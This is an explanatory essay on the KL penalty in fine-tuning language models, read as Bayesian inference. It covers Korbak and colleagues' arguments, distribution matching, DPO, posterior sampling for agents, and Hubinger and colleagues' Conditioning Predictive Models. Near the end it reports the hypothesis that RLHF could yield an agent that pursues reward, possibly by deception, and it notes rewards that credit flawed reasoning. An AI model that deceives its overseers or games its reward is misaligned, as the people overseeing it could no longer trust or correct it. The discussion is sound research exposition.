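The argument for a trust region is weaker when a program computes the reward. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests, was not trained on the reference model's text, so it doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from that model. It can still be wrong, for example by giving full marks to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. But the reference model may write such answers too, so the policy's distance from it is a poor guide to where the errors are.

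Many developers have dropped or loosened the penalty for this kind of training. DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, has no KL term. ProRL keeps one but resets the reference model during training. Each reset returns the log ratio to zero, so the penalty restrains drift since the last reset but doesn't limit total drift. This resembles PPO's limit on each step, but it applies over many steps. With a frozen reward model, such resets would undermine the trust-region argument, because the reference would move away from the data used to train the reward model.

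TMax and Lambert's lecture show that the practice was still common in 2026. But when a training run combines checked answers with a learned reward for style or helpfulness, the original problem remains wherever the learned reward applies.

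## The penalised objective read as Bayesian inference

Under the purposes examined so far, the KL penalty is a safeguard against faults in the reward or the training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty is instead part of the problem's definition, because the policy that maximises the penalised reward is the result of updating the reference model on new evidence by Bayes' rule.

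### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence is observed. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

In this reading the hypotheses are texts. The reference model ρ is the prior, exp(r/β) plays the part of the likelihood, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. A likelihood cannot exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them achieves this without changing the tilted distribution. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −2, −1 and 0. With β = 1:

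| Output | Prior | Likelihood, exp(r) | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.135 | 0.095 | 35% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.368 | 0.074 | 27% |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 | 37% |

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial, represents the evidence with a variable O that equals 1 when behaviour is optimal, and defines p(O=1|y) as exp(r(y)). Levine grants that this definition may look "peculiar and arbitrary" at first, and justifies it by the posterior it leads to.

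The products in the table add up to 0.268, which is p(O=1), the probability that an output from the reference model counts as optimal. If a program draws outputs from the reference model and keeps each one with probability exp(r), it keeps 26.8% of them on average, and the outputs it keeps are distributed according to the posterior.

### The lower bound

For a language model, the sum that normalises the posterior runs over too many texts to compute. Variational inference avoids the sum by searching a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Here the family is every policy the network can represent. The search maximises a lower bound on log p(O=1), which Korbak, Perez and Buckley derived in the same way as Levine.

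The probability of an optimal output is a sum over all texts:

log p(O=1) = log Σ ρ(y) · p(O=1|y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y) changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over the policy's texts:

log p(O=1) = log Σ π(y) · [p(O=1|y) · ρ(y) / π(y)]

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. (For the numbers 1 and 4, the two are 0.92 and 0.69.) Moving the logarithm inside the sum therefore gives a lower bound:

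log p(O=1) ≥ Σ π(y) · log [p(O=1|y) · ρ(y) / π(y)]

The logarithm of p(O=1|y) is r(y), and what remains is minus the log ratio of the two models:

log p(O=1) ≥ Σ π(y) · [r(y) − log (π(y) / ρ(y))] = E[r] − KL(π, ρ)

The right-hand side is the penalised objective with β = 1. For any other β, the likelihood is exp(r/β), and multiplying both sides by β gives the usual form.

The bound falls short of log p(O=1) by exactly KL(π, π*), as the identity from KL control shows. In the example, log p(O=1) is −1.32:

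| Policy | Average reward | KL(π, ρ) | Bound | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −1.60 | 0 | −1.60 | 0.28 |
| Always C | 0 | 2.30 | −2.30 | 0.99 |
| Posterior | −0.98 | 0.34 | −1.32 | 0 |

All the ingredients of this interpretation existed before 2022. Kappen and colleagues had described optimal control as an inference problem in 2009, and Jaques and colleagues had used the word "prior" for their pretrained network. According to a footnote in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022), Ziegler and colleagues had stated the formula for the optimum in 2019 without a derivation or a reference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley added the interpretation and several claims that they drew from it.

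### Collapse without a prior

Without the penalty, the best policy always writes the single text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from two other problems, inaccurate rewards and insufficient exploration. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every text, the best policy would still write only one, which all three consider undesirable.

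For some tasks, such as translating a sentence, a single best output may be enough. They reply that a model's probability distribution also shows how uncertain it is. Methods that use the whole distribution, such as taking the most common of several sampled answers, can also do much better than the single likeliest output.

The penalised objective differs less from the unpenalised one than they suggest, because with a small β its optimum also puts nearly all the probability on one text whenever rewards differ. When many texts share the highest reward, as correct solutions to a mathematics problem do, the unpenalised objective gives the same score to a model that always writes one of them as to a model that spreads its probability over them all.

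They also claim that the Bayesian view explains where the penalty comes from. In the derivation above, the KL term comes from the prior, so nobody has to add it. But we still have to choose a likelihood instead of a penalty. Suppose p(O=1|y) rose linearly with the reward, from 1/3 for A to 2/3 for B and 1 for C. The posterior probabilities would then be 50%, 29% and 21%, and A, the output with the lowest reward, would remain the most likely.

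One point in favour of the exponential is that adding two rewards multiplies their likelihoods, which is how Bayes' rule combines independent pieces of evidence. With a fixed β, updating on one reward and then on a second therefore gives the same posterior as updating on their sum.

### Choosing a target and reaching it

The Bayesian view divides fine-tuning into choosing a target distribution and then finding a way to produce text from it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley compare these two tasks to modelling and inference in statistics, and consider their separation the view's main advantage.

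The target does not have to involve an exponential. If a chatbot must never swear but may otherwise behave as before, the likelihood can be 1 for clean text and 0 for the rest. The posterior then excludes text with swearing and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. We can reach it by training a policy, or by sampling from the original model and redrawing whenever a reply contains a swear word.

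This division helps sort the failures described earlier. Stiennon and colleagues' policies raised the reward model's score while the summaries got worse because the target was wrong. When GX-Chen and colleagues' model settled on one of two equally rewarded numbers, training had missed a target that was fine. The two kinds of failure can also offset each other. If the target rests on a faulty reward, a run that stops early may produce better text than one that gets closer to the target.

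### Matching a chosen distribution

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, had already based a method on this separation. They first specify properties that the model's output should have, either in every text (such as being about sport) or only across the output as a whole (such as mentioning a female character in half of the texts). The target is the distribution with these properties that has the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model.

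With one property, marked by φ(y) = 1 if a text has it and 0 if not, the target is

p(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(λ · φ(y))

Suppose 10% of the pretrained model's biographies mention a woman and the goal is 50%. The odds must rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so exp(λ) is 9 and λ is about 2.2. For more complicated goals, the method samples texts from the pretrained model, weights them by exp(λ · φ(y)), and adjusts λ until the weighted averages match the goals.

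This is the tilted distribution for a reward of 1 per mention and a β of 1/2.2, or about 0.46. The goal determines β here, whereas in RLHF someone picks it and then observes its effect. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues object that β in KL control is a setting "without a clear meaning".

They also say that reward maximisation cannot express a goal such as having 50% of texts show some property, because it scores one text at a time. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) calls distribution matching strictly more general than RLHF. The 50% goal is out of reach if the reward is fixed in advance and there is no penalty, but with the penalty, setting r(y) = β log (p(y)/ρ(y)) makes the tilted distribution equal to any target p that gives every text some probability. The real advantage of the method is that it provides a procedure for getting from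 the desired property to the right weights.

Khalifa and colleagues also train the policy differently from RLHF, minimising the divergence in the other direction, KL(p, π). The algorithm draws texts from q, a recent version of the policy, and raises the probability of each text y in proportion to p(y)/q(y). It replaces q with the current policy only when the current policy is closer to the target p.

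#### The comparison with KL control

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues added a baseline from reinforcement learning. Without it, the probability of every sampled text is pushed up, by different amounts. When q is the current policy, the baseline makes the push proportional to p(y)/π(y) − 1, which is positive for texts the policy produces too rarely, negative for those it produces too often and zero for those at their target probability.

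They compared four methods on GPT-2 with 117 million parameters: Khalifa's method with and without the baseline, Ziegler and colleagues' KL control, and REINFORCE with the reward alone. In six tasks, every text had to meet a condition, such as containing the word "amazing" or being classified as positive in sentiment. Before training, about one in 10,000 of GPT-2's texts contained "amazing", so the target distribution's KL divergence from GPT-2 was about log 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

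REINFORCE soon met the conditions but moved far from GPT-2 and lost variety. The penalty in KL control limited the movement, but variety still fell and training was very unstable. Both distribution-matching versions stayed much closer to GPT-2 and kept their variety. The baseline helped most with small batches. With 256 texts per batch, the version with the baseline took a million samples to get "amazing" into half of its output, and the version without it never reached that level.

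The comparison does not show why the results differed, because the methods differed in target, direction of divergence and algorithm. KL control with a finite β shifts the odds towards rewarded texts, while Khalifa's method imposes a strict condition. If texts containing "amazing" earn a reward of 1, β has to be 0.109 for the word to appear in half of all texts and 0.072 for it to appear in 99%. On four further tasks, which set goals for the output as a whole, the team tested only the two distribution-matching versions.

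### Is reinforcement learning the wrong framework?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley used results of this kind to support their most ambitious claim, that reinforcement learning is not an adequate formal framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue by double dissociation that reinforcement learning leads to degenerate text when there is no divergence to minimise, while minimising a divergence works well even without reinforcement learning. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success of RLHF, and that calling the method reinforcement learning is only a redescription that happens to fit.

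The penalised reward contains log π, so, unlike an ordinary reward, it changes whenever the policy does. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show why standard algorithms work anyway. The extra term in the gradient averages to zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to one. Khalifa's method cannot be written as maximising a reward in this way. Using the unscaled ratio ρ(y) exp(λφ(y)) / π(y) as the reward would be pointless, since its average is the same constant for every policy that gives each text some probability.

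Later work has weakened the first half of the dissociation, because the reasoning models and agents since trained on program-checked rewards without a KL penalty did not all degenerate. Reinforcement learning can also include a divergence in its reward, as KL control has done since 2007. The argument shows that reward maximisation alone is a poor description of RLHF with a learned reward, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion.

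### Training on comparisons without a reward model

The formula for the optimum also led to a new algorithm. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is as hard to compute as ever, but a reward model trained on comparisons needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels:

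r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log [π*(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x)] − β log [π*(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x)]

This difference is the log odds of a person preferring y₁. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts the policy being trained in place of π* and adjusts it until these log odds fit the labelers' choices. DPO needs no separate reward model and doesn't sample text from the policy during training.

Suppose the policy has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. The two log ratios then differ by log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the log odds are 0.139, which predicts a preference rate of 53%. To predict 73%, the policy would have to change the relative odds by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. A small β therefore allows large movements here too, and training does not measure the divergence over the texts the policy now writes.

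DPO depends on the formula that Ziegler and colleagues had stated in 2019. It does not require anyone to regard ρ as a prior.

### Sampling from the posterior without training

The Bayesian reading applies more directly to methods that leave the model unchanged. The simplest is the program described above, which draws from the reference model and keeps each text with probability exp(r/β), where the highest reward is zero. Its output follows the posterior exactly, but the number of draws per kept text grows at least exponentially with KL(π*, ρ). This growth also limited Ziegler and colleagues' reweighted samples.

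Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, reduce the computation needed by discarding poor attempts before they finish. They wanted to improve agents built on models such as GPT-5.1, which outsiders can query but not train. The prior is the unchanged agent, and the hypotheses are whole attempts at a task, such as finding a product in an online shop.

Their program runs 15 attempts in parallel. At chosen steps it updates each attempt's weight:

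new weight = old weight · exp(V(now) − V(before) + r(before)/β)

V estimates how much reward the attempt will still collect, so the weight rises when that estimate rises. The program then draws 15 attempts from the current set in proportion to their weights, which makes several copies of promising attempts and drops most of the poor ones. The team obtained V by fine-tuning a smaller open model on recorded attempts.

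These are the scores for the best attempt of each set, with OpenAI's models running without their built-in reasoning:

| Task | Model | One attempt | Best of 15 | 15 attempts with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
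| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the gain came from making 15 attempts. Resampling usually added to it, but made results worse in the last row. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 already did so well on TextCraft that V had little variety to learn from, and the program cut off some good attempts. On SciWorld they also compared the method with GRPO, using the small open model Qwen-2.5-3B for both. With 25 attempts per task, resampling beat the published scores for the GRPO-trained model.

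The experiments test guided search more than they test a match to the posterior. The exact formula requires the logarithm of an average of exponentials, but the team trained V to predict the sum of future rewards. They also report the best attempt, which is not a typical sample from the posterior.

Levine points out that if the environment is random, conditioning whole attempts on success also selects for good luck. Suppose an agent can accept a certain reward of −1 or take a gamble that pays 0 or −10 with equal probability, and the prior favours neither option. With β = 1, the posterior probability of the gamble is 58%, although its average reward is −5. Levine addresses this with variational inference that keeps the environment's probabilities fixed, which reduces the gamble's probability to 2%. Hwang and colleagues' target treats the environment as part of the policy, so it has the same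 bias towards good luck. A program can discard unlucky attempts in a simulated shop, but not after making real purchases.

### How strong is the evidence?

Ordinary Bayesian inference conditions on something that was observed, but in RLHF nobody observes O = 1, and a reward model's score is not the log-likelihood of any observation. The difference between two responses' scores is the log odds that the first beats the second in a comparison, so exp(r) behaves like odds, which have no upper limit, rather than a probability.

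A real observation would give a weaker update than exp(r). Suppose a labeler compares an unknown output with B and prefers the unknown one. Under the reward model, this event has a probability of 27% if the output is A, 50% if it is another copy of B and 73% if it is C. The posterior probabilities of A, B and C are then 52%, 28% and 20%, so A remains the most probable, whereas weighting by exp(r) makes C the most probable.

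β makes the gap wider. In Bayesian inference the likelihood fixes how far the evidence moves the prior, but in RLHF the developer decides. Dividing the reward by 0.05 raises exp(r) to the 20th power, as if 20 independent observations had all pointed the same way. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 corresponds to 50. An adaptive controller even reverses the usual order, because it fixes the distance between prior and posterior first and then adjusts the strength of the evidence to produce it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on settings such as β. They also say that it does not yet explain why reward rises with the square root of the divergence during training.

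The theorem describes the optimum, which Ziegler and colleagues' main runs did not reach. Even a policy that scores close to the optimum may cover only part of the posterior. With β = 0.02, a policy that covers only a tenth of the posterior's probability, in the right proportions, scores just 0.046 points below the optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley credit the Bayesian structure with preserving the original model's variety, but at the coefficients developers use, the objective only weakly penalises losing that variety.

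### Conditioning a predictive model

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) apply the Bayesian reading to AI safety. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of text in the world. A prompt sets a condition, and the model predicts what would follow if that condition held. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF only adds another condition, such as "this text is helpful". The alternative is that training produces an agent that pursues reward, possibly by deception. If the hypothesis is true, developers can concentrate on choosing a safe condition.

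If the 2022 theorem held in practice, they write, the KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. The penalty sets the size of the update, and with no penalty the update is infinite, as if the evidence were certain. For example, the reward could be 1 if a predicted camera image contains a cat and 0 otherwise. If cats appear in 1% of images, their share rises to 2.7% with β = 1 and to 99.6% with β = 0.1. The posterior becomes the original distribution conditioned on a cat only as β approaches zero.

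Hubinger and colleagues call limiting results of this kind "only suggestive" of what happens in practice. They do not think the theorem covers runs that stop early instead of using a penalty, although they take Gao and colleagues' findings as a hint that the difference may not matter much. They also describe how training could still produce an agent. A predictor that has learned to model a helpful agent contains machinery for pursuing goals, and training on a narrow task might keep that machinery and discard the rest. They suggest that a KL penalty or continued pretraining could prevent this by forcing the model to remain a general predictor.

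The theorem cannot rule out such an agent. It concerns the probabilities of texts on the training prompts, and an agent that writes the same texts with the same probabilities has the same divergence. The theorem also doesn't determine behaviour on other prompts, where InstructGPT lost some of its abilities despite the penalty.

Hubinger and colleagues treat mode collapse as a sign that real training departs from the theorem. They are right when the answers are equally good, but when rewards differ slightly and β is small, the collapsed policy may be the posterior.

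A defender of the Bayesian reading can reply that conditioning does not require an observed event. We can legitimately ask what the model would write if the text were good, and a training run that misses the answer is a failure of inference, which is already distinct from a bad target in the theory. The objection about scores also has a practical answer. Hubinger and colleagues propose asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using its logarithm as the reward, or at least keeping the reward within fixed limits so that it cannot cause an unlimited update. If people judge one reply 80% likely to be harmless and another 40%, then at β = 1 the update doubles the first reply's probability relative to the second's, as Bayes' rule requires. At β = 0.05 the ratio would instead grow by a factor of about a million, so a developer who wants the reading to be literally true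 has to accept a much weaker update than those OpenAI used.
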